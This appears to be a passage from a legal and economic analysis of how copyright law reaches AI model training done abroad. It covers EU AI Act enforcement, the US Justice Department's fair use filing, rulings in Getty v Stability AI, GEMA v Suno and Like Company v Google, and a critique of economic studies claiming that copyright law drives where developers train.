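The Commission announced in July that it would enforce the requirements for copyright policies and training summaries from August, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reads them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* as a sign that the AI Office expects providers to have a representative and documentation in place, and either to have signed the Code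 or to comply with its three chapters in another way. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

No fine, market restriction or formal case over the copyright duty has become public. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and the Commission promised signatories leniency in the first year of the Code if they acted in good faith. So far the Commission has raised r more through the promises of the 21 signatories than through punishment. Developers that have not signed, train abroad and regard recital 106 as ineffective have not yet had that view tested in public.

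### The American government's filing on fair use

On 1 September 2026 the US Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the consolidated lawsuits that publishers have brought against OpenAI in New York. The government uses such statements to give its view in cases where it is not a party, and judges do not have to follow them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* that the department argued that training on publishers' work is fair use, and that rules holding back the American AI industry threaten national security and help "foreign adversaries who are not so encumbered".

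The department also argued that licensing costs would give the largest technology companies an oligopoly on training. This is plausible for new companies that cannot afford licences, but OpenAI is not one of them. Graham James, a spokesperson for The New York Times, replied that the administration was siding with a handful of trillion-dollar companies, and that these companies simply need to pay fairly.

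The department and EU legislators both worry that developers under strict rules will lose to developers under lax ones. Recital 106 addresses this by applying the EU's conditions to every developer that sells there, while the department wants American courts to spare developers the cost of licences at home. If the department prevails and the recital is valid, an American company could train a model lawfully in Virginia and still face a restriction in Europe because it ignored opt-outs.

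A company can still comply with both US and EU law, because fair use permits copying without a licence but does not oblige anyone to copy reserved works. OpenAI is arguing in a New York court that its past copying was fair use, and it has also promised, by signing the Code, that its crawlers will follow robots.txt. The conflict is therefore more between the two governments' policies than between legal obligations. It would sharpen if the Commission restricted an American model over copying that American judges had found lawful.

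### The copyright review

The Commission is reviewing the 2019 directive. It collected evidence in May and June 2026, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *EU copyright law roundup* (2026). A second, targeted consultation ran from 29 September to 3 November. AI is one of the consultation's four subjects, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026), and the European Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment* has a section on licensing and enforcement for generative AI.

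Pressure for new legislation has grown during the review. On 10 March the European Parliament voted for a lasting solution on AI and copyright (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026). The vote was a request, because Parliament generally cannot propose EU laws itself. In November, ahead of a meeting of culture ministers, Germany and ten other member states urged the Commission to propose legislation to protect copyright in the age of AI (Euronews, *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules*, 2026). On 1 December members of Parliament adopted a recommendation on AI in the cultural and creative sector, by 21 votes with three abstentions (Schlinger, *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten*, 2026).

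The Commission has not published a proposal. If it does, lawmakers could move the wording of recital 106 into an article, which would answer the objection that a recital cannot create a duty. They would still have to decide whether authors could sue over copies made abroad or only the Commission could act, and how to check what a developer had copied in Singapore.

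## Three lawsuits that test copyright's reach over foreign training

Recital 106 is an attempt to reach foreign training through the rules for selling AI models in the EU. Copyright owners have also tried to reach it in court, under copyright or related rights. In November 2025 an English judge held that an image model built abroad was not an infringing copy of a photo agency's pictures. In July 2026 a Munich court held an American company liable for copying songs in the United States and for storing them in a model on German servers. A Hungarian publisher's case against Google is before the CJEU. No court of last resort has decided any of these disputes.

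### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, for training on its pictures without permission. Britain's TDM exception covers only non-commercial research, so Getty had a promising claim if the training took place in Britain. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims* reports that Getty dropped the training claim at the close of the trial because it could not show this. Getty also gave up its claims over the pictures Stable Diffusion produced, and its database right claim fell away, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*.

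Stability's London headquarters did not help Getty's case, just as the German company in the earlier example could train on rented servers in Singapore without breaking German law.

The judge, Joanna Smith, therefore never ruled on whether training a commercial model in Britain infringes copyright, so developers cannot cite her judgment as permission to train there. According to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, she required her order to state that Getty had withdrawn the claim at the very end and that the court had not decided it.

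Getty still had a claim for secondary infringement. British law makes it unlawful to import, possess or deal in an article that one knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. An imported article can count as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed. The rule suits a shipment of books printed abroad without the author's permission. Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Getty applied the same reasoning to software, arguing that making the weights in Britain would have infringed its copyright, so bringing them into Britain was unlawful.

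According to CMS, Smith agreed that an AI model can in principle be an "article", even though it is not a physical object. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not contain any copies of Getty's photographs.

Getty argues that an "infringing copy" does not have to contain an actual copy. The wording of the test gives this some support, since the test depends on how the article was made, and developers copy pictures to make model weights. But the argument would also cover a chair designed with pirated software. The furniture company copies the software unlawfully when it designs the chair, but few people would call the chair an infringing copy of the software. A book printed abroad is different because it contains the author's text.

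In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. According to Tobitt (2025), she thought it had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" and for software more generally. The IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that she refused Stability permission to appeal against its one defeat. That defeat concerned trade marks, because early versions of the model had reproduced Getty watermarks.

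Getty took its argument to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Before the hearing, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) wrote that the judges might look at what ministers and members said in Parliament when it passed the 1988 copyright act, and might reach the same result for different reasons.

A victory for Getty would also leave a gap, because the weights enter Britain only when someone there downloads the model. People who use the web version send their prompts to servers abroad, where the weights stay. Taylor Wessing presumes that the web version would not infringe, which would give Stability a workaround. The burden would then fall on developers who publish their weights, but not on those who sell access to a model hosted abroad. Nothing in the purpose of copyright law explains why the more open developers should be the ones held liable.

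### GEMA v Suno and copying in the United States

GEMA, the German collecting society that licenses music and collects royalties for composers, songwriters and publishers, sued Suno in the Munich Regional Court I, a court of first instance. Suno is an American company whose service generates songs from text prompts. On 31 July 2026 the court largely ruled in GEMA's favour. It granted an injunction, ordered Suno to supply information and declared that Suno owed damages. The law firm Reed Smith (2026), relying on the court's press release and the judges' remarks, describes the ruling as the first major European one to find that unlicensed training outside the EU can infringe copyright. Suno could still appeal.

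The case concerned the music of six well-known songs. Suno did not dispute that its training data included them, or that it had extracted the recordings from YouTube by bypassing the site's "rolling cipher", a technical measure that protects its streams.

The court first had to decide whether it could hear the claim over copying in the United States. It relied on section 131 of Germany's Collecting Societies Act, which determines where collecting societies may sue. The judges read the section as giving them international as well as local jurisdiction, so that a society can bring related claims, including those over acts abroad, in one court.

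Only collecting societies can rely on section 131 to bring copying done in the United States before a German court, so the ruling gives most copyright owners no means of suing in Germany over foreign training. A record label, a newspaper or a novelist cannot use it, and even a music publisher that GEMA represents could not have done so on its own. German writers and visual artists also have collecting societies, which might try the same argument, but a society can enforce only the rights that its members have entrusted to it.

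After accepting jurisdiction, the court applied American law to the copying in America, as territoriality requires. Unusually, the judges decided the fair use question themselves, although Suno had argued that they had no jurisdiction to assess it. They went through the four fair use factors without obtaining expert advice on American law.

The Munich judges found that fair use did not apply, because simple, open-ended prompts had produced songs substantially similar to the originals. This distinguished Suno from Anthropic and Meta, which won favourable rulings on training in California in 2025. In those cases, the authors who sued had not shown that the models' outputs closely resembled their books. The Munich judges added in court that Suno's service created competing works that could replace the originals.

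The Munich court's reasoning is a plausible reading of the American cases, but American judges may disagree with it. Two of the three major record labels are suing Suno in Massachusetts, where the court has yet to decide whether the training was fair use. The Munich ruling has no direct effect on that case. A month after the ruling, the US Justice Department told a New York court that training on publishers' work is fair use. Suno could therefore win in Boston and lose in Munich over the same copying under the same American statute.

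The EU's AI Act did not help Suno either. According to Reed Smith, the judges said that a provider can have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, as Article 53 requires, and still be liable for infringement. Citing recital 107, they said the Act is meant to make it easier for copyright owners to enforce their rights.

Eight days before the ruling, GEMA launched a licensed dataset of roughly 178,000 sound files for developers of AI music tools, and it has already signed its first customer. GEMA's lawsuits support this business, because each ruling against unlicensed training makes the dataset easier to sell.

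### Memorisation as a way around territoriality

The second part of the ruling matters to far more owners. The court found that certain versions of Suno's model, stored on servers in Germany, had memorised the songs. If a model contains a song closely enough to reproduce it, storing the model on a server also stores a copy of the song there. Because the copy is in Germany, German law applies to it, wherever the training took place.

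An owner who uses this argument has to show only that the model contains the work and that someone copied the model to a server in Germany. The Munich court held that such storage infringes the German reproduction right and that the German TDM exception does not cover it. The owner does not have to prove where the developer trained the model, which Getty could not do, or find a special rule of jurisdiction, as GEMA had to for the American copying.

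GEMA's main evidence was the music that Suno's service returned when GEMA's side entered a song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style. The court recognised original elements of the song in that music and combined this finding with research on how models retain training data.

Suno said its weights contain only mathematical patterns and generalised features. It blamed the resemblances on GEMA's prompts, some of which GEMA had entered more than a hundred times. The court replied that the prompts specified only lyrics and style, so the music must have come from the model.

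The court is probably right about this. Lyrics narrow the range of suitable melodies but do not contain one, and a model that was never trained on the song would be very unlikely to produce its melody by chance, even in a hundred attempts. The repetition matters more to the question of how often ordinary users would receive an infringing song, which an owner seeking damages for lost sales would also need to answer.

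Scholars also dispute whether a model's ability to output a work shows that it stores a copy. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue that training encodes patterns and does not reproduce works. Elsewhere Guadamuz compares a model to a person who reads a copy in one country and then recites or summarises it in another. The recital may be a reproduction, but the person is not carrying a copy across the border. The comparison is less helpful for weights, because they are a file that anyone can duplicate. If a short prompt reliably retrieves a song from that file, it is hard to say why the file's unusual format should matter, especially as the EU reproduction right covers copies "in any form".

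The same Munich court had already accepted this theory in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case over song lyrics in ChatGPT. OpenAI's appeal is pending before the Munich Court of Appeal, and no German appeal court has yet ruled on the memorisation theory behind both decisions.

The English and German rulings on whether models contain copies can both be right on their facts, although they seem to conflict. Smith found that Stable Diffusion did not contain Getty's photographs, while the Munich judges found that Suno's model did contain six particular songs. Smith also accepted that a model can be an "article", so an owner who proved that a model had memorised a particular photograph would have a stronger case in England than Getty had, even if Getty loses its appeal.

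This route mainly helps owners of works that appear many times in the training data, such as hit songs and famous pictures, because models tend to memorise those. A freelance illustrator whose drawings each appeared once will probably find nothing to retrieve, and would then have no claim on this basis even if the developer copied every drawing. Owners also have to find memorised works by prompting the model for them one at a time.

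Developers can respond by keeping the weights out of strict countries and serving customers from elsewhere. That would end the claim over storage but not the claim over output. The Munich court held Suno, not its users, responsible for the infringing songs generated in Germany, and found that merely offering the model and the application there infringed the right of communication to the public. Developers can instead reduce memorisation, for example by removing duplicate works before training. This deals with both claims and also protects copyright owners from the copies most likely to compete with their works.

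In the arbitrage condition, memorisation raises r, the share of the strict country's legal cost that still applies to a model trained abroad. The increase is large for a model that can reproduce many protected works and close to zero for one that cannot. Memorisation adds no legal cost for the training itself.

### Like Company v Google

According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the Hungarian case concerns a July 2023 article on the news site balatonkornyeke.hu, which reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to summarise the article. The answer included details that were not in it: a pool 25 metres long on the Tihany peninsula and critics who feared for the dolphins and the environment.

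Like Company, which runs a website funded by advertising, sued Google in Budapest. It alleges that Google trained Gemini's models on its articles and reproduced them in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. It relies on the press publishers' right rather than on copyright in the articles. This separate right, in the EU's 2019 copyright directive, gives publishers established in the EU control over certain online uses of their publications by internet services.

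The Budapest court referred four questions to the CJEU, two on training and two on the chatbot's answers. The European Copyright Society called the reference "factually murky" and urged the judges to be cautious. A judgment that answers broad questions on limited facts would bind courts across the EU in much better documented cases.

In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the training questions. He cited the lack of evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles and, according to the CJEU's summary, also reasoned that training a model is not an "online use" of a press publication. On this view, a publisher cannot use the press publishers' right against training inside or outside the EU, and would have to rely on copyright in the articles.

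#### The provisional view on training

Szpunar discussed training anyway, to assist the judges, but warned that he would sometimes express "a provisional view only" on such matters. He reads the EU's general TDM exception as usually permitting training, though not by developers who bypass technical protection measures.

KIberblick reports that Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a valid opt-out, along with Google-Extended, a setting that lets websites refuse the use of their pages for Google's AI models. He thinks a refusal in a website's terms of use might also be enough, if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. His emphasis differs from that of a Hamburg appeal court, which held in December 2025 that the opt-out before it was not necessarily machine-readable enough to be effective. Szpunar's test would favour copyright owners more as software improves at reading ordinary sentences, because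 a refusal that crawlers could not interpret in 2021 may well count in 2026.

For owners who want to check whether a developer obeyed their opt-outs, he points to the training summary that the AI Act requires.

#### Training outside the EU

The provisional part of the opinion discusses, under its own heading, whether EU law can protect copyright owners against training outside the EU. The CJEU's press release does not mention this discussion. Szpunar considers the training questions hypothetical, so the judges can decide *Like Company* without ruling on foreign training, and they may well do so.

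Guadamuz describes an exchange at the March 2026 hearing in which Google argued that a court must examine each act separately. On this view, Hungarian law might apply to an answer that Gemini gives in Hungary, but not to training in another country. Szpunar suggested that a court might have to look at the whole chain of acts to establish where the damage occurred, and cited *Acacia*, a CJEU case on design rights. Google replied that copyright consists of distinct rights, so reproducing a book is one act and distributing the copy is another.

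Guadamuz sides with Google. He fears that if judges merge the two stages, they could treat any later use of a model as a continuation of its training, even if the output reproduces nothing protected. They might also treat training that was lawful where it happened as part of an infringement elsewhere.

Merging the stages would not necessarily help owners either. A court that treats training and sale as one act still has to decide where that act took place. If it chose the place of training, that country's law might govern everything, including sales in Europe, and a permissive state's exception would reach further than it does today. If it chose the place where the owner suffered the harm, the strict country's law would govern the training. Owners want the second result, but the single-act theory does not require a court to choose it. Advocates General also ask questions to test arguments,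 so the exchange does not show what Szpunar concluded.

#### The chatbot's answers

Szpunar's advice on the other two questions is firmer. He considers that the press publishers' right can apply to Gemini's answers without breaching territoriality, and that fetching articles to compose those answers is an online use. According to the CJEU, whether that use infringes depends on whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall, and whether the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may repeat the facts in the article.

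The provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. Rijo reports that Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly agree to this reuse by leaving their articles freely accessible. But the dolphin summary does not appear to meet his test, because most of its details were invented, and invented details such as the pool do not reproduce anyone's expression.

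According to AFP's *La justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026), the judges should rule within about six months, and they follow their Advocates General in most cases. A Google spokesperson welcomed the view that EU law permits training on publicly accessible information.

### The three cases and a model trained in Singapore

The table separates the acts in the three cases, because the courts applied different laws to different acts by the same developer.

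| Act | Place | Law applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getty: training on photographs | Outside Britain | None | Claim withdrawn, no ruling |
| Getty: bringing the weights into Britain | Britain | British | No infringement; under appeal |
| GEMA v Suno: copying songs for training | United States | American | Infringement, no fair use; not final when reported |
| GEMA v Suno: storing memorised songs in the model | Germany | German | Infringement; not final when reported |
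| GEMA v Suno: generating similar songs | Germany | German | Suno liable, not its users; not final when reported |
| Like Company: training on articles | Not established | EU, provisionally | Questions inadmissible, but training usually allowed (advice only) |
| Like Company: answers based on articles | Hungary | EU | May infringe, though the example probably does not (advice only) |

The Singaporean company from the previous section, which scraped the open web in Singapore and trained a chatbot on it, would face little risk in England as the law stands. A British copyright owner could not sue it under British law for copying in Singapore, and a model that contains no copies is not an infringing copy when it is brought into the country.

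If Getty wins its appeal, a court considering downloads would ask whether making the weights in Britain would have infringed copyright. Britain has no exception for commercial training. The company's permission under Singapore's section 244 would not count, because the court would treat the weights as if they had been made in Britain. If Taylor Wessing is right about the hosted version, the company could still let British customers use the model on servers in Singapore.

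*Like Company* would matter to the company mainly if its chatbot retrieves news. Under Szpunar's approach, the chatbot could not lawfully bypass a French newspaper's paywall or repeat the wording of its articles to European readers. Training in Singapore would be no defence, because the claim does not concern training.

It is less clear how much contact with Europe a foreign service needs before EU copyright applies. The test might be whether the service targets people in a member state, or only whether they can reach it. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* notes that recent EU legislation appears to use targeting. In an earlier case, which ended without a judgment, Szpunar suggested that accessibility might be enough for a member state's law to apply. The company could avoid EU copyright law under a targeting test by not courting European customers,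 but under an accessibility test it would have to block them.

The Munich ruling would affect the company most. If it rented a German server to give customers faster answers and the model had memorised protected works, storing the model there would infringe German copyright under the court's reasoning. Section 244 would not help, because it excuses only copies made in Singapore. The company would also be liable for infringing output in Germany.

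A German collecting society could go further and sue in Munich over the copying in Singapore. But the court would have to apply Singaporean law to that copying, just as it applied American law to Suno's. The developer could therefore plead section 244, which developers generally cannot expect to do abroad. Section 244 suits developers better than fair use does. It does not require a court to weigh the effect on the market for the original works, and the Singaporean government's position is that its limit on purpose applies only to the training phase. Output similar to the original works, which defeated Suno's fair use defence, would matter less.

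Suno itself might still lose under Singaporean law, because the exception requires lawful access and Suno bypassed a technical measure to obtain the recordings. Singapore's courts have not decided whether a measure that blocks downloading also controls access when anyone can listen to the song for free.

German judges could also refuse to apply a foreign rule that is manifestly incompatible with German public policy, but they would need a stronger reason than Singapore's exception being more generous than Germany's. If they applied the exception, a company that had met the conditions of section 244 would have a stronger defence against the training claim in Munich than Suno had with fair use.

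## Evidence on whether copyright law moves AI activity

The court cases affect how much of a strict country's copyright law a developer avoids by training abroad. That matters for AI regulation only if copyright influences where developers train. Most of the economic studies that lobbyists often cite as proof do not measure this influence.

The weakest claim the studies could support is that countries with permissive copyright law have more AI activity, such as patents, research papers and start-ups. This could be true for reasons unrelated to copyright. A stronger claim is that permissive law causes some of the extra activity. Ministers in Britain and Australia heard a more specific claim, that developers choose where to train their models based on copyright law.

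A law can increase a country's AI activity without moving any training there from abroad. If an exception allows a start-up in Leeds to fine-tune a model it would otherwise have given up on, Britain gains a product without another country losing one. Training can also take place abroad without showing up in the usual statistics, such as papers and patents. The UK government notes that British-based firms such as Google DeepMind have produced frontier models trained in other countries. DeepMind's London researchers can still write papers and file patents in Britain, so those measures are a poor guide to where the copying happened.

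### The study behind the 38% figure

According to figures that recur in this debate, countries with permissive copyright law produce 38% more AI patents and 32% more AI ventures each month than restrictive ones. Douzenis cites both figures in *Copyright, AI training and the economics of innovation*, an essay for the consultancy Oxford Economics.

The original study, Christian Peukert's *Copyright and the Dynamics of Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), compared countries on research papers, open-source projects, patent filings and new companies. Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, is not the Peukert who co-wrote the copyright chapter of the EU's Code of Practice.

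In an article for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, Peukert explains that the study sorts countries into three groups. Green countries, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, have broad exceptions. Yellow countries, including most of the EU, allow TDM with restrictions. Red countries, including most of South America, allow only the use of excerpts. Peukert then used linear regressions to estimate how much the groups differ when income, population and research spending are held constant.

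*The TDM equation* (Thelle, Tranholm-Mikkelsen and Andersen, 2026) includes charts adapted from the study that show its data sources and rough dates. The patent data come from the US patent office and go back to the 1960s. The company data, from the database Crunchbase, and the research papers both start around 2005. The code, from the software platform GitHub, starts around 2012. The groups diverge mainly from the late 2010s.

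The study supports a correlation between permissive copyright law and AI activity, but it has several weaknesses as evidence that one causes the other.

The controls leave out much of what AI companies need, including venture capital, chips and electricity. The United States has both permissive law and Silicon Valley, and controlling for income and population does not separate their effects. Counting patents filed in the United States probably adds to the problem, since American companies are likely to file at home.

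Britain also seems not to belong in the permissive group, because its TDM exception does not cover commercial training. It has the third-largest AI sector in the world, so moving it out of the group would probably narrow the gap.

Causation may also run the other way, because a government that wants an AI industry may pass an exception as part of its plan to build one. Singapore did this alongside its Smart Nation programme. To separate the law's effect from the plan's, a researcher would have to show that the trend in a country's AI activity changed after the law changed. American fair use cannot be tested this way because it is decades older than the modern AI industry.

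Peukert's later reading of the figures is more cautious than other people's use of them. In *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), written for the European Parliament, Peukert calls the relationship a correlation and says it is difficult to separate copyright from everything else in a study across countries. That analysis puts the difference at about 0.5% faster growth in research output, patents and new ventures, but doesn't give a time unit. A 38% gap would take a little over five years to open up at 0.5% a month, but about 65 years at 0.5% a year.

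Companies that cite Peukert's numbers to support exceptions rarely mention Peukert's policy advice. Peukert warns that creators produce less once they learn that developers train on their works, which would eventually leave developers short of fresh data. In Peukert's economic model, an unpaid exception with an opt-out is the worst option, because it shrinks the available data and pays nobody to create more. Peukert prefers statutory licensing, under which developers may use any work and pay a royalty set by a public authority. Even if permissive law increases AI activity today, the long-run effect could therefore be smaller or negative.

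### Smaller and older associations

Before generative AI, Christian Handke, Lucie Guibault and Joan-Josep Vallbé studied copyright's effect on data mining in academic research. Peukert cites their 2021 paper alongside the 2025 study as evidence that countries with relevant exceptions tend to generate more research output. The 2021 paper is a useful precedent for the claim that permission requirements discourage some projects, since a university researcher who needs a publisher's consent may drop the project. It is weaker evidence about companies, because a large developer can rent servers in another country.

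The UK government cites a 2017 study by Palmedo, which found that technology and hardware firms in countries with fair use spent 5.25% more on research and development than firms in countries with more restrictive law. This difference is much smaller than 38%, though it is in spending rather than patents. The government also cites research by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, which found that AI investment is more intensive in countries with flexible copyright. The government adds that this does not imply causation.

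Britain's history does not fit the association well. According to the UK government, companies based there developed about 11% of the world's "notable" AI models in 2010–14, about 3% in 2020–24 and none in 2025. This decline came after Britain made its law slightly more permissive by introducing a research exception in 2014. Other countries may still have pulled ahead partly because their laws were looser, and the government thinks copyright is probably a barrier to training frontier models in Britain. But a law that barely changed cannot by itself explain such a steep fall, and the government also points to the availability of computing and the cost of energy.

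### Seven Asia-Pacific economies

*How Copyright Frameworks Influence AI Competitiveness* (Oxford Economics, 2026) compares copyright law in Australia, India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand with each economy's performance in AI, covering research and development, digital infrastructure, the readiness of the wider ecosystem, and adoption. It is a consulting report that names no client, so it is not clear who paid for it.

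Singapore has the clearest and most flexible law of the seven, according to Douzenis, and performs strongly in every area. Japan's law is also flexible, and the country does well in research and patents, but it has weaknesses elsewhere that its copyright law has not fixed. Australia has the least flexible law and performs modestly in frontier research. India, Malaysia and Thailand have more uncertain or restrictive rules, and also lack infrastructure, talent or investment.

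Seven economies are too few to separate these influences. Singapore has money, skilled staff and data centres as well as an exception, while India, Malaysia and Thailand are short of several of these. Australia is the most informative case because it is rich and has an inflexible law. Douzenis describes it as having weak frontier research but substantial investment in digital infrastructure and AI adoption. This is consistent with copyright discouraging model development more than it discourages data centres or the use of AI, but one country is too little evidence to establish this.

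Oxford Economics concludes that copyright is only one component of a successful AI industry. The comparison supports an association between copyright law and AI activity, but it does not test whether any developer moved.

### What drives the projections

Projections estimate the economic effect of a change in the law before it happens. Companies with a stake in the outcome funded most of these projections in this debate, although the projections' assumptions matter more than their funding.

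Project DisCo, a blog that CCIA runs, warned before the *Like Company* hearing in March 2026 that Europe could lose €1.2 trillion if the CJEU restricted data mining. CCIA Europe and Google then commissioned the study by Thelle and colleagues, of Implement Consulting Group. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), written for the Lisbon Council with funding from Meta, compares an opt-out with a licensing requirement. In Britain, the consultancy Public First published *Why text and data mining matters for Britain's businesses*. Microsoft commissioned the firm's research on data mining.

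| Source | Headline figure | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Project DisCo | €1.2 trillion of EU output at risk | A restrictive ruling would wipe out the whole forecast gain from generative AI |
| Thelle and colleagues | €600 billion a year at risk in the EU | Restrictions would delay adoption by a year and leave Europe with weaker models |
| Biga | €942 billion by 2035 from keeping the opt-out | A licensing requirement would deliver none of the forecast gain |
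| Public First | Up to £26 billion at risk in British life sciences alone | Companies' survey answers predict what they would do under a different law |
| UK government | No figure for the effect of copyright | Effects depend on whether other countries stay permissive |

#### The €1.2 trillion

Thelle and colleagues estimate that adopting generative AI could add €1.2 trillion a year to EU output after ten years, mostly by helping office workers, nurses, salespeople and others do their jobs faster. The figure does not measure what copyright law could cost, but Project DisCo presented all of it as a possible loss.

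The study CCIA Europe later co-funded does not support that claim. Thelle and colleagues put €450 billion of the €1.2 trillion at risk, and reach €600 billion by adding losses in research and AI production. The €1.2 trillion is also a gross figure. It corresponds to a productivity gain of about 0.8% a year, or around 0.35% net of the growth AI would displace from other technologies.

Of the €450 billion, €175 billion comes from assuming that restrictions would delay AI adoption by one year. The paper calls this delay conservative but does not estimate it from a past change in copyright law. It cites in support a survey in which 53% of EU enterprises named unclear legal consequences as a reason for not using AI, but that answer covers every kind of law. In official British survey data, copyright risk was preventing or delaying AI adoption at around 1% of businesses.

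The other €275 billion depends on a Swiss experiment. Researchers fine-tuned one small language model on two versions of the same dataset, one of which left out material whose licences did not permit the use. Without that material, the model's score on a test of complex reasoning fell from 0.51 to 0.25, but its scores on simpler tasks hardly fell. Thelle and colleagues used the drop to estimate how much less work AI could help with across Europe.

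The experiment shows that removing data can damage a model, but not what would happen under a licensing requirement, because developers could buy some of the missing data. The calculation also depends on Europeans using the weaker models. If the EU restricted only training within its borders, a bank in Frankfurt could keep using a model trained in Virginia. The €275 billion figure therefore depends on either a rule that also binds imported models, such as a strong version of recital 106, or developers withholding their best models from Europe. Thelle and colleagues list rules for models trained abroad among the restrictions that worry them, but do not separate the cost of those rules from the cost of restricting local training.

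#### The licensing baseline

Biga's central scenario also starts from €1.2 trillion, the additional output that an unrestricted exception would bring by 2035. Opt-outs would cost €258 billion of that. Biga says the EU keeps the remaining €942 billion by having an opt-out instead of a licensing requirement, so the scenario must assume that a licensing requirement would bring none of the additional output.

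This is hard to believe. Developers already sign licences, and Peukert counted publicly reported deals worth at least $300 million by September 2025. People in a country that requires licences can also use models trained elsewhere, as the British do. Thelle and colleagues, who, like Biga, prefer an opt-out, expect €750 billion of the adoption gain to remain under their package of restrictions. They also attribute the full €1.2 trillion to the present law, which has opt-outs, whereas Biga attributes it to a law without them.

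Biga says technology capital is so mobile that strict rules will make firms relocate. If so, that mobility should reduce Europe's loss, because relocated firms can still sell their models there, although Europe would lose some jobs, investment and expertise. Thelle and colleagues attribute about €200 billion of a total potential of €1.65 trillion to producing AI, so even losing all of it would cost far less than €942 billion.

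#### British surveys and the official assessment

CCIA's *Estimating the impact of a TDM exception* (2025) estimates how an exception for commercial mining would change investment in Britain over twelve months. The consultancy Europe Economics produced the estimate from a survey of developers and investors. According to CCIA, 99% of respondents said AI development relies on mining publicly available data. Their need for data does not show that British law decides where they invest. Respondents who want an exception also have a reason to say it would make them spend more.

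*Big Tech 'Fantasy Economics'* (News Media Association, 2026) presents a publisher-funded review by the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum of three British forecasts, including those for CCIA and Microsoft. The reviewers found that all three treat copyright as the main constraint on AI and neglect skills, computing, energy and land. None counts losses to the creative industries, so the forecasts cannot be used to distinguish growth from a transfer of money from publishers to technology companies.

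CCIA replied that two of the forecasts start from existing levels of investment or data mining, which already reflect energy prices and other constraints. This fairly answers part of the criticism, but the forecasts still depend on estimates of how much activity an exception would add while British electricity stays expensive, and those estimates are based on what companies say they would do.

The UK government declined to quantify any of its four options. Its assessment compares them against two possible futures. In one, developers keep training on unlicensed works in permissive countries, and a British exception changes little because large companies can already train elsewhere. In the other, courts or technical barriers elsewhere push developers towards licences, and a British exception could attract more training and cost authors more.

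In the assessment, officials project that the AI sector could be worth £20–90 billion a year by 2030. They calculated this range by starting from the sector's £11.8 billion in 2024 and applying growth of 10% to 40% a year, rates based on earlier technologies from railways to mobile phones. The calculation does not include copyright, so the range does not estimate the gain from an exception or the loss from a strict law.

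### Where training takes place

The UK government says that most frontier training takes place in countries such as the United States, and that it knows of none in British data centres. But companies in Britain develop frontier models, and officials value that work at about £2 billion in 2024. Designing a model involves less copying than training it does, which may be why the two can happen in different countries.

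Chips and staff make up most of the cost of training. Peukert reports estimates by Cottier and colleagues that hardware accounts for 47–65% of the development cost of leading models, staff for 29–49% and energy for 2–6%. A cluster also needs a large and reliable power supply, so a shortage of power can rule out a site even where its price would not. Capital matters too, since the most expensive training runs could cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A country with deep capital markets and plenty of power has an advantage whatever its copyright law.

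The UK government puts the market for AI training datasets at £2.2 billion, about 1% of global investment in AI. But developers copied much of their data without paying for it. If every country required licences, data's share of investment would rise, so today's spending understates how much copyright could matter.

Developers' behaviour in the United States is stronger evidence. Whether training there is fair use remains unsettled, while Singapore and Japan have statutory exceptions. If legal certainty decided where companies train, some of the largest American developers should have moved frontier training to one of these countries. Yet in March 2026 the UK government still described the United States as the place where most models are trained. In terms of the arbitrage condition, the expected cost of American litigation has apparently been lower than the extra cost of moving.

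Copyright law could still narrow the choice of countries. A company might rule out those where training clearly needs a licence, such as Britain and Australia, and then choose among the rest on power, chips and capital. The UK government could then be right both to say that its law effectively prohibits foundation model training and to doubt that an exception would be enough to attract any. A permissive law would let a small state compete for training but would not give it much of an advantage over the United States.

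The industry's own forecast makes a similar assumption about data centres. Thelle and colleagues leave Europe's €30–45 billion of potential AI infrastructure unchanged under restrictive copyright law, because they consider data centre and computing investment less directly tied to it. Their study therefore provides no evidence that strict copyright law drives away data centres.

### The search for a developer that moved

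None of these studies documents a developer choosing a training site for copyright reasons, and no such case was found in the British and Australian government papers, though several examples come close.

*Permission to Learn*, a report by the British think tank Onward, says that legal uncertainty prompts developers to train in the United States, Japan and Singapore. Its best example is Stability AI, a London company that says it trains entirely outside Britain. This fits the claim, but Onward does not show that legal uncertainty was the reason. Stability may have gone abroad for cheaper or more available computing. After Getty sued it for training in Britain, it also had a strong reason to stress that the training took place elsewhere.

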